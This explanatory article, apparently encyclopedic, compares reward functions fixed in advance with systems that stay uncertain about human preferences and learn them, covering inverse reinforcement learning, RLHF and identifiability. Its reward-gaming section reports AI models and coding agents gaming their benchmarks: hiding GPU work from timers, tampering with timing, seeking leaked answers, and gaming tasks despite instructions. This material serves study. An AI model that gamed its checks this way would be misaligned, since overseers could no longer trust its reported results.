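# Reward uncertainty and human-AI interaction compared with one-shot reward specification

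## Reward functions and three ways to supply them

In artificial intelligence, a reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state, action or outcome. A system built around one chooses its actions to maximize the total over time. For chess, the rule is easy to write. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives 1 to every winning position, −1 to every losing one and 0 to all the others, which covers what the player cares about. Most of what people want from a machine has no such rule. For example, a household robot that helps with dinner should be quick, avoid making a mess and help cook whatever the person feels like eating that night, but nobody has a formula that weighs all of these.

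Broadly, designers can either settle the reward before the system acts and then let the system pursue it, or build a system that treats the person's preferences as unknown and learns about them while it helps. The choice affects whether the system ever has a reason to ask a question, and what it does when someone tries to stop it.

### The decision problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For the robot in the kitchen, a *state* is a full description of the situation, including what is on the counter, which pans are dirty, and whether the water is boiling. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as chopping an onion. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action (a washed pan usually comes out clean, but occasionally it slips and breaks). "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend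 on how the kitchen reached its current state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state.

The reward function scores each step, and the *discounted return* adds up the scores, giving later ones less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Suppose serving dinner has a reward of 10, each step of work has a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. A plan with two steps of work before serving has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. A plan with four steps of work has a return of about 3.1. Because pans sometimes slip, the robot's planner compares policies by their expected return, the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

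Here the reward is part of the problem statement. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this arrangement the "standard model", in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He finds the same arrangement outside AI, among control theorists who minimize cost functions and economists who maximize welfare.

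### Learning from what a person does

Now suppose the person wants either soup or salad tonight, and the robot can't directly observe which. A system's *hypothesis space*, written Θ, is the set of reward functions it considers possible, and θ stands for one member. Here Θ contains two reward functions, one for a soup evening and one for a salad evening.

The starting probabilities are the *prior*. Going by past dinners, say 0.4 for soup and 0.6 for salad. Then the person takes a large pot out of the cupboard. This counts as evidence only if the system has a *human model*, an assumed probability of each human action given θ. Say that a person who wants soup reaches for the pot first with probability 0.6, and a person who wants salad does so with probability 0.1, perhaps to boil some eggs. These two numbers are the *likelihoods*. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales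 the results so that they add up to 1:

P(θ | action) = P(action | θ) × P(θ) ÷ (the sum of the same product over every member of Θ)

For soup the product is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and for salad it is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Dividing each by their sum, 0.30, gives a *posterior* of 0.8 for soup and 0.2 for salad. If the person next gets out a lettuce, which has likelihood 0.05 under soup and 0.5 under salad, the same calculation lowers the probability of soup to about 0.29.

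Much depends on the human model, which someone has to supply. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, begin by assuming that the person is "close to rational". Their prior puts more weight on human policies that are nearer to optimal, and they then correct it with observations. A further complication is that the likelihood of an action depends on the human's whole policy, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) illustrates with a task where a human and a robot build one of two block shapes together. For example, if a person makes a habit of getting the pot out early so that the robot will notice, that action is stronger evidence for soup than the same movement from someone who pays the robot no attention.

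To choose an action, the planner multiplies each action's reward under each hypothesis by the probability of that hypothesis and adds the results. The sum is the action's *expected utility* ("utility" here means the same as reward). Suppose the robot has three options. It can tip the last tomatoes into the pot, which helps a lot with soup but ruins a salad. It can wash up, which is mildly useful either way. Or it can ask which dish the person wants and then do whichever of the other two is better, with 1 subtracted from the reward for the interruption.

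| Action | If soup | If salad | Expected utility with soup at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip in the tomatoes | 10 | −40 | 0 |
| Wash up | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 9 | 1 | 7.4 |

Soup is four times as likely as salad, and tipping in the tomatoes is still the worst of the three.

### When the goal is the hidden part

In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the system cannot observe the whole state. It uses its observations to maintain a probability distribution over the hidden part, technically called a "belief", and chooses actions based on that distribution. A robot looking for a cup with a poor camera faces this problem. Fern and colleagues make the person's goal the hidden part instead, so the assistant observes the kitchen and every move the person makes, but not which dish the person has chosen. This is like having a separate MDP for each dish,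 all with the same kitchen, where the assistant stays in one MDP throughout but isn't told which. *NOPA* (2023) describes a closely related problem for home helpers, in which the expected reward is the probability that the current state of the house satisfies the person's goal, minus the cost of the helper's own action.

Even when only the goal is hidden, planning is hard in the worst case. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether any assistant policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a fully predictable effect. No efficient general method is known for PSPACE-complete problems. They add that the cases used in the proof are rather pathological, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. People working in a kitchen usually reveal more about their goals than this.

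### Frozen rewards, running estimates and distributions

Discussions of "learning the reward" often conflate three quite different designs: a frozen reward, a running estimate of the reward, and a probability distribution over possible rewards that the system uses to plan.

In the one-shot design, called a *frozen reward*, the designers choose one reward function before the system acts, and the system never revises it. The function can be written by hand or inferred from data by an algorithm. *What is ambitious value learning?*, a forum essay on specifying what an AI system should do, covers both kinds with one model, in which the system contains an explicit utility function and maximizes it. Van Roy also treats them together, because either kind is likely to be wrong somewhere in a complex environment. In one common method of inferring the function, people choose between pairs of behaviours,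 an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices, and the system then trains against the result. A company that collects new choices every month and fits a new function is still using a frozen reward between releases, because the revision happens outside the system that acts.

In the kitchen example, designers who looked at past dinners and kept only the more likely hypothesis would set the reward for salad permanently. The robot would then wash up whatever the person took out of the cupboard, which would be harmless but not much help on nights when the person wants soup.

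With a *running estimate*, the system also acts on one reward function at a time, but revises it as data arrive. When the pot comes out, the estimate switches to soup, and a planner that treats soup as settled scores adding the tomatoes at 10, asking at 9 and washing up at 2. The system therefore adds the tomatoes. If the lettuce appears a minute later, the estimate switches back to salad, but the tomatoes have already been used. With these numbers, which are chosen to make the point, the running estimate does worse on average than the frozen reward despite using more data, because the planner always treats its present estimate as final. Judged by that estimate, any later revision also leads to worse actions, so a plan that blocks new data can score higher than one that doesn't.

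The remaining design keeps the whole *distribution over rewards* and plans with it. Its planner uses the last column of the table and accounts for how the probabilities will change with new evidence. It picks the question because that has the highest expected return, 7.4, so no one has to program a preference for asking. Van Roy illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie that kept track of its uncertainty about the wish could have checked whether the king meant food as well. The forum post *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* describes any process for learning a reward as a function from histories to probability distributions over rewards, which is enough to assign a value to any policy. A frozen reward is the special case where the distribution doesn't depend on the history.

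Storing a distribution over rewards is not enough if the robot can't ask and will never learn more about the person's wishes. The planner then needs only the average reward of each action, 0 for the tomatoes and 2 for washing up, and a robot given those two numbers as its fixed reward would behave the same way. (Planning on the likeliest hypothesis instead of the average would still send the tomatoes into the pot.) Russell concedes in his essay that uncertainty that nothing can resolve drops out of the calculation and leaves an ordinary problem with a definite objective. This simplification fails once further evidence about the objective can arrive, so for Russell the main difference between the standard model and his proposal is the flow of information about preferences from people to the machine while it runs.

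### How the idea developed

The worry predates most of the techniques. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The line is often quoted, but it is easy to forget that Wiener was writing about machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with once they have started, because the action is too fast and too hard to reverse. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which can bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. People can therefore avoid the problem either by getting the purpose right beforehand or by staying able to intervene.

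Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a purpose from behaviour, took the first approach. Russell had written about it in 1998, and in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell worked on recovering a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. They found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, and they proposed heuristics for choosing one. In the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues (2014), the assistant acts while still unsure of the person's goal, but the person is effectively part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), made the person a second player who can choose to teach. In their game, which most researchers now call an assistance game, the human and the robot share one reward that only the human knows at the start.

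Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) made the case to general readers in three principles, which he intends as guidance for developers, not as code. The principles are that the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible, that it is initially uncertain about what those preferences are, and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. In the terms used above, the uncertainty is a prior over Θ, and the human model links behaviour to preferences. Russell finds it odd that the field took so long to adopt this view. In the 1980s AI researchers stopped assuming that a system knows the state of the world and the effects of its actions for certain, but most of them still assumed that it knows its objective. One of his examples is a program that recommends medical treatments, which cannot know at the outset how a particular patient weighs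 the options.

Several years after the book, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AssistanceZero* that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings. They explained that planning under uncertainty is intractable in general and that the method needs an accurate model of the human user. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game in which the assistant observes only the human's actions. They measure success by how far the human and assistant fall short of the best joint policies in hindsight.

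## Writing the reward in advance: what it assumes and where it fails

A hand-written reward function is the simplest kind of reward fixed in advance. Its author thinks of some situations, chooses numbers that lead to good behaviour in them, and perhaps tests the system in a few more. But the function also assigns a number to every other possible situation, and the planner relies on those numbers just as much. The function doesn't indicate which numbers its author considered and which the formula produced without the author thinking about them.

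*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that drives across open ground to a target. She expects grass and dirt, trains a perception system to recognize them, and writes a reward that favours quick routes and discourages driving on grass. If the robot then comes to lava, the perception system produces a meaningless classification, and the reward function turns it into a number. If that number is higher than the one for grass, the robot drives into the lava, even though Alice never decided that lava was better than grass.

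More testing has limited value because a planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score, so it doesn't encounter mistakes in the reward function at random. Suppose the function badly overrates one plan in a million. A weak planner will probably never find that plan, but a strong one will find it and choose it. A reward function can therefore work well for years and then fail when someone installs a better planner.

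### Reward gaming

Reward gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour that scores highly without achieving what the reward's designer intended. In a clear case, *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a language model to write faster programs for graphics chips, rewarding it for each program's measured speed. The benchmark timed a program by recording a start and an end on the chip's main queue of work, which is accurate as long as the program keeps all its work in that queue. The model learned to write programs that ran work in extra queues, which the timer did not measure. Of 250 programs, 82 (32.8%) used this loophole, producing an apparent overall speedup of 18 times.

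The fix is to wait for every queue to finish before recording the end time, which is easy once someone has noticed the trick. The following year, *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark for graphics-chip code, still caught agents moving work into background threads and unrecorded queues. It added checks for hidden work and for tampering with the timer.

The best-known older case is a boat race, which OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) introduced as an example of a misspecified reward. As DeepMind (2020) describes it, the intended goal in the game Coast Runners was to finish the race quickly, but the agent also got a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. The blocks were there to make learning easier, since an agent that gets a reward only at the finish line may never reach it. A safe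 way to give this kind of help is to use what DeepMind calls "potential-based" rewards, which add reward for progress and subtract it when the boat loses ground, so a full circle gives no net reward.

Even a small reward for a useful intermediate step can cause this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that can either stay at an intermediate step or move on to the real goal, after which it must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the reward for the intermediate step is a twentieth of the reward for the goal, a system that stays there receives that twentieth at every moment. A system that moves on receives the full reward so rarely that its average is lower, so the policy that maximizes the written reward never reaches the goal.

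Current coding agents also game their tests, at rates ranging from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026). Hard problems seem to make this more likely. In Gui's *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), nearly every model looked for leaked answers, mostly on the hardest problems, even though the environment was built so that answers could not leak. These agents were not maximizing a written reward at the time. Gui attributes the behaviour to a shortcut they learned earlier, in training environments that did leak answers.

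Asking a model to respect the intention behind a task does not reliably stop it from gaming the task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints results from the evaluation organization METR in which a model gamed the task 80% of the time with the original prompt and 95% of the time when asked to use only the methods that the designer likely intended. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that gaming was more than 43 times as common on one set of tasks as on another. METR suggests that this may be because the model could see the whole scoring function in the first set, though those tasks may also have been harder.

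A reward can also change behaviour where it doesn't apply. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example, ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, though, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward wasn't applied, as in samples with it.

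### What happens when the reward leaves something out

Failures like these can happen even when the reward is written carefully. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that, under certain conditions, fully optimizing any reward that omits something people value will eventually do harm.

In one model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the robot's reward includes only some of them. The attributes compete for shared resources, so at the limit of what is possible, one can increase only if another decreases. The robot keeps moving to states with a higher reward until it can't increase the reward any further.

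To see the effect with just two goods, suppose the kitchen robot divides 4 units of effort between cooking and tidiness. The first unit of either is worth 8 to the person, and each further unit is worth half as much as the one before. Tidiness can also go below zero, because the robot can cook more by leaving spills and dirtying every pan. The first unit below zero reduces the total value by 16, the next by 32, and the reduction keeps doubling. In general, v units of either good are worth 16 × (1 − 2⁻ᵛ). The written reward includes only the cooking.

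| Cooking | Tidiness | Written reward | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 22 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | −1 | 15.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −2 | 15.75 | −32.25 |

At first the robot helps, and after two units of cooking the kitchen is as good as it can be. The written reward still rises with every further unit, so the robot continues. The last two units in the table add 0.75 in cooking but take away 48 in tidiness. The loss grows because each extra unit of the rewarded good adds less value, while each unit taken from the other good does more harm.

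The general theorem needs a condition on the states that are both possible and worth at least some level u to the person. For every u, this set must be *compact*, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If so, then for any u, however low, full optimization of any incomplete reward brings the person down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds: without compactness, there is some incomplete reward for which the guarantee fails. Diminishing returns are the main ingredient of a simpler condition that is sufficient for compactness. As an attribute grows, the value it adds per unit of resource must fall towards zero. (Utility and resource use must also be sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, and the resource cost of an extra unit must never shrink towards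 nothing.)

Each assumption matters. If a unit of cooking were always worth 2 and a unit of tidiness always worth 1, the trade would always be a gain and leaving out tidiness would do no harm. If tidiness could not go below zero, the robot would finish at 15, where it started. The theorem also concerns optimization carried to its limit and doesn't predict how soon the outcome turns bad, so a weak or slow optimizer might stop near the best row of the table. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a recommender system care about four things, including advertising revenue and community well-being, but can put only two of them into the reward. Whichever two they choose, the overall value eventually falls below its starting level.

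A simulation in Hadfield-Menell's (2021) doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that it is safer to include irrelevant features in a robot's model than to leave out relevant ones. The robot learned a person's preferences from imperfect orders and overrode the orders that looked like mistakes. With irrelevant features in its model, it learned more slowly but eventually did just as well. When relevant features were missing, it was still wrongly overriding the person after 100 steps.

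### Two remedies for an incomplete reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it. Any gain in the written reward is then a real gain, as long as the reward values the mentioned attributes correctly. But the robot must avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed. It may also be unable to do much. In the two-good example, holding tidiness at 4 leaves no effort for cooking.

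The other remedy is regular interaction. At fixed intervals the person looks at the state of the world and then keeps the reward, replaces it or switches the robot off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot could destroy a lot of tidiness for a tiny gain in cooking before the first check, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which takes from unmentioned attributes only what it needs to raise the mentioned ones. The person then puts into the reward whatever currently gives them the most value per unit of resource. Small steps are guaranteed to help, and the person updates the reward while that guarantee still holds.

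How often the person checks matters, relative to how fast the robot works. In the example, a person who checks after every unit can stop the robot at 24, while one who checks only after six units finds the kitchen at −32.25. The robot must also not prevent the person from changing the reward. If the robot works efficiently and leaves the unmentioned attributes alone, repeated updates lead to the best possible state.

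This is a good argument for revising rewards, but it doesn't show that the system itself needs to be uncertain about them. The robot in the model treats each reward as final until the next one arrives. Only the person learns, and the model assumes that the person can see what has happened and knows what they care about most.

### The argument from control theory

An analogy with control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems, gives a broader argument for feedback. In principle, someone could program a car with no sensors to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles by predicting the weather, the traffic and the friction of every stretch of road, and working out each turn of the wheel beforehand. In practice, a car whose heading is wrong by one degree drifts about 1.7 metres sideways for every 100 metres it travels, so it soon leaves its lane and the rest of the plan no longer matches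 its position. A car with sensors needs a much less precise plan, because it can detect the drift and steer back. Control theorists can prove that some feedback controllers will reach their goal even when an adversary pushes against them, provided the pushes are limited in size. For any plan without feedback, there is typically a push within that limit that makes it fail.

A reward written in advance for the indefinite future has to specify what is good in circumstances nobody has imagined, including ones created by new technology. People's preferences may also change. On this view, a system that acts for a long time needs to keep getting new information about what people want.

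The analogy needs some care, because a robot with a fixed reward can still change its plan. It can have excellent sensors and correct every error in its route, but it can't correct the destination its reward specifies. If that destination is wrong, good sensors only help the robot reach the wrong place more reliably. To correct the destination, the robot needs feedback about what people want, which a camera pointed at the road doesn't provide.

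A more serious difference is that the driver knows the destination is Los Angeles, while people often don't know what they value until they have lived with the results, and sometimes not even then. This weakens the analogy but doesn't defeat it, because someone who could never write down a formula for a good dinner can usually tell when one is going wrong, and that is often enough to steer by. Steering fails when the harm is slow or hard to see, or when the system's own actions shape what the person comes to want, because the system is then correcting towards faulty feedback. As systems become more capable, people may also face questions they cannot judge without help, though better tools, including other AI systems, could provide some of it.

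### Treating the written reward as evidence

The remedies described so far all need someone to supply new information. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues asked how much a system could learn from the original reward by interpreting it less literally. They compare this to conversation. If someone says that some of the apples are red, a listener concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. In *inverse reward design*, the system infers what the designer probably wanted from the reward they wrote and the training environment they had in mind.

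The rewards in this work are weighted sums of features. If φ(ξ) counts how many cells of each terrain a route ξ crosses, a list of weights w gives the route a reward of w·φ(ξ), the sum of each count times its weight. The designer has true weights w\* in mind and writes down w̃. The human model is

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β × the expected true return of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment)

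"True return" means the return under w\*. Under this formula, a designer is more likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour during training, and β sets the designer's assumed skill. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) spells out that using the formula requires knowing which rewards the designer could have written and what behaviour each would have produced.

Suppose that on Alice's training map, her reward sends the robot across six cells of dirt and one of grass to the target. The true return is the target's weight, plus 6 times the weight of dirt, plus the weight of grass, plus 0 times the weight of lava. The last term is zero whatever lava's weight is, so Alice's reward is equally likely whether she hates lava or loves it. Using Bayes' rule, the system can work out that her reward provides no information about lava's weight, so it keeps the probabilities from its prior.

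The calculation takes a lot of compute because Bayes' rule also requires a sum over all the rewards Alice could have written, with a planning problem to solve for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the calculation either by sampling a limited number of alternative rewards, or by treating the behaviour that w̃ produces as β demonstrations from Alice and applying inverse reinforcement learning.

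### Planning for the worst case

The system now has a distribution over rewards, but if it can't ask Alice anything, maximizing expected reward would again ignore the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use *risk-averse planning*. The planner draws a set of possible weights from the posterior and chooses the route whose lowest reward under any of them is highest:

ξ\* = argmax over ξ of (min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ))

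For example, suppose the target is worth 10, each cell of dirt −1, and each cell of lava −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability. A direct route crosses three cells of dirt and one of lava, so its total reward is −3, 7 or 17, with an average of 7. A detour over seven cells of dirt always gives 3. A robot that maximizes the average reward crosses the lava, while one that follows the worst-case rule takes the detour. The caution comes from this added rule, whereas the robot in the kitchen example asked the person a question simply because it was maximizing expected utility.

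In worst-case planning, adding a constant to one candidate reward doesn't change which route it favours, but it can change which candidate looks worst. The candidates therefore need a common reference point. In the experiments, the best one was the average feature count from training, which favours routes like the ones the robot would have taken there. Taking the worst case separately at each step also worked better than taking it once for the whole route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because a single candidate then has to rate only one kind of terrain badly, rather than all of them at once.

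"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps and measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor that could detect lava, but the training maps contained no lava. A second version imitated reward gaming. Two sensors agreed throughout training, but on the test maps one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. In both versions, the robot using inverse reward design entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally.

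Two harder versions had no lava reading, only 50 raw numbers for each cell. The results were about as good as before when the designer's reward was a formula over those numbers, but every method did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target. The robot that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. For inverse reward design, working from already classified terrain made it harder to find a reward that matched the designer's behaviour and to estimate how uncertain that reward was.

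The designers in these tests were simulated, so the tests show that the method works when its human model is roughly right, but not that real designers make mistakes of this kind. Hadfield-Menell's thesis adds studies of human participants, who wrote a separate reward for each of five environments. The system then combined these rewards into one distribution. This took less design effort than writing a single reward for all five environments and improved performance in new ones.

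The method also depends on what the hypothesis space contains. If the features were the terrain's red, green and blue values, there might be no weighted sum of them that matched what Alice wants. Worst-case planning also makes the robot cautious about everything new, so a robot that avoids lava because nobody mentioned it will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to compute a cautious policy, but a cautious robot still needs more information to tell lava from gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to getting it.

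## Inferring one reward from a fixed set of human data

People who can't write down what they want still act on it, so designers can try to infer the reward from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does this by searching for a reward that would explain the behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that scores highly.

Copying the behaviour itself would be simpler than inferring a reward, but the forum essay *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* objects that imitation stays close to what people can already do. A chess program that learns only from strong players' games might become slightly better than any of them, but inventing completely new strategies requires something like a reward to maximize. Rewards also transfer better to new settings. Someone who wants soup in one kitchen would want the same thing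 in another, but a robot that copied their movements in the first would open the wrong drawers in the second.

### The Boltzmann model

IRL needs a human model, and perfect rationality is a poor choice, because a single slip by the person would then rule out the true reward. A common alternative is the *Boltzmann model*, in which people usually choose well and make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones:

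P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q_θ(s, a))

Here Q_θ(s, a) is the expected return, under reward θ, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. Suppose that on a soup evening the person has only two actions, getting out the pot, with a Q of 5, and getting out the lettuce, with a Q of 3. With β at 1, the person gets out the pot with probability e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + e³), or about 0.88. With β at 0 the probability is 0.5, and with β at 3 it is above 0.99.

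In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) multiply these probabilities over all the observed actions and use Bayes' rule to get a posterior over rewards. A one-shot design then keeps only a *point estimate*, a single θ that the system treats as correct. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, when the person's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm, which chose among rewards heuristically, amounts to picking the most probable reward under a prior that favors near-zero rewards in most states.

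The same formula covers comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. With a demonstration, the options are everything the person could have done instead, which the system has to guess. With a comparison, they are just the two behaviours on show, ξ₁ and ξ₂:

P(ξ₁ preferred | θ) = exp(βR_θ(ξ₁)) ÷ (exp(βR_θ(ξ₁)) + exp(βR_θ(ξ₂)))

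R_θ(ξ) is the total reward of ξ. The choice probability depends only on the difference between the two totals, so with β = 1, the person again chooses the option whose total is higher by 2 with probability 0.88. One comparison usually conveys less than one demonstration. If both routes in a comparison end at the goal, the person's choice provides no information about how much the goal is worth. A demonstration of walking to the goal does provide some, because the person could have taken many routes that miss it.

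### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The main use of comparisons today is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons of short stretches of behaviour to train reward predictors for Atari games and simulated robots (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). With a language model, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt.

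The developers then fit a *reward model*, which gives a score r(x, y) to answer y for prompt x. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and add one that produces a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the human choices as probable as possible, by maximizing the average of

log (1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(x, rejected answer) − r(x, preferred answer))))

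This is the logarithm of the comparison formula with β = 1. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly after subtracting a KL penalty, which grows as its answer probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. The penalty matters because the scores are most reliable for answers like those that people compared.

The reward model is a frozen reward in the sense used earlier. It gives each answer a single score without indicating how uncertain that score is. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) attributes over-optimization, in which the chatbot learns to produce answers that the model overrates, to this overconfidence. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot determine both the average score for each answer and the spread around it,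 but that both become identifiable with extra labels for whether individual answers clear two fixed thresholds.

### Why many rewards fit the same data

A reward is *identifiable* from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. Often the reward is not identifiable, even when the model of the human is exactly right. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the basic reason, which is that two rewards that lead to the same behaviour also lead to the same data, so no method that uses only the data can tell them apart.

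The simplest case is *positive scaling*. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best action in every state unchanged. In the Boltzmann model, doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling β, so the choices determine the scale only if β is known. Adding the same constant to both totals also leaves a comparison unchanged. In RLHF, the scores of all answers to one prompt can therefore shift by the same amount without affecting the comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that fixing the score of a reference answer makes the best-fitting reward unique.

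*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, with 0 for states where the task is over, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the discounted return, the amount Φ adds when the agent enters a state is subtracted when the agent leaves it, so everything cancels except −Φ at the starting state. All plans from that state shift by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In the dinner example from the first section, two steps of work give −1 each, serving gives a reward of 10, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 10 once the onions are chopped and 0 in every other state.

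| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chop the onions | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8 |
| Cook them | −1 | −1 + 0 − 10 = −11 |
| Serve | 10 | 10 |
| Discounted return | 6.2 | 6.2 |

This person would cook exactly the same dinners under the shaped reward, even though it implies that they love chopping onions and hate cooking them. The potential-based rewards that DeepMind recommends for the boat race don't change which behaviour is best. This makes them safe, but it also means that behaviour can't reveal them.

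Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate how much of the reward this leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The person's action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they provide only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. In a kitchen with 100 states and 5 actions, perfect knowledge of the person's policy would leave 100 of the 500 numbers undetermined. This is because each choice depends on both the immediate reward and the value of what follows. Observing people with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with different discount factors, can separate these two influences and determine the reward up to a constant.

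Data also can't determine the reward for situations they don't include. Alice's training map contained no lava, and a set of human comparisons has similar gaps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore recommends interpreting RLHF conservatively, as a method that can produce useful policies even though the comparisons determine the reward only partially, and only for the kinds of answers they cover.

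### When the ambiguity matters

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. If the same dinner is best under every reward that fits the data, the robot can use any of those rewards. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turn this into a general test. They group rewards that would produce the same data, and separately group rewards that would give the same result in the intended use. The data are sufficient if every group of the first kind fits inside a group of the second. Some of their results follow, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of the human.

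| Data | What stays open | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect planner | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal where the planner goes | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann planner | Potential shaping; how a step's reward divides among its possible results; unreachable situations | Yes |
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole runs | Shaping that treats all starting states alike; unreachable situations | Yes |
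| Error-free comparisons of whole runs | At least all of the above for comparisons, plus scale | Not always, if outcomes are uncertain |

Error-free comparisons reveal less about a person's reward than noisy ones do. Someone who never errs will always choose soup over salad and salad over burnt toast, which reveals the order but not the size of the gaps. The robot then can't tell whether a 90% chance of soup and a 10% chance of burnt toast is better than a certain salad. Someone who errs in the Boltzmann way mixes up options more often when they are close in reward, so the error rate reveals how close they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) makes a similar point about demonstrations, with cases where perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward and some irrational behaviour reveals everything. The benefit of noise depends on the errors following the assumed formula, and a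 later section covers what happens when they don't.

The "yes" entries also stop applying when the environment changes. Suppose a washed pan comes out clean 95% of the time and breaks 5% of the time, and that a clean pan is worth 2 and a broken one −20. Washing up is then worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 on average. A reward of 0 for a clean pan and 18 for a broken one has the same average, so it leads to the same behaviour in this kitchen. In a kitchen with fragile pans that break half the time, washing up is worth −9 under the true reward but 9 under the wrong one, so a robot using the wrong reward would still wash the pans.

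Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. If an action's possible results have different probabilities in the new environment, a reward that fits the old demonstrations perfectly could give that action any average value. A result this strong holds only if the reward depends on what an action leads to, as it does here. Comparisons are better in this respect because a person who compares an evening with a broken pan to one without it directly reveals the value of the breakage.

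### When the person's planning is also unknown

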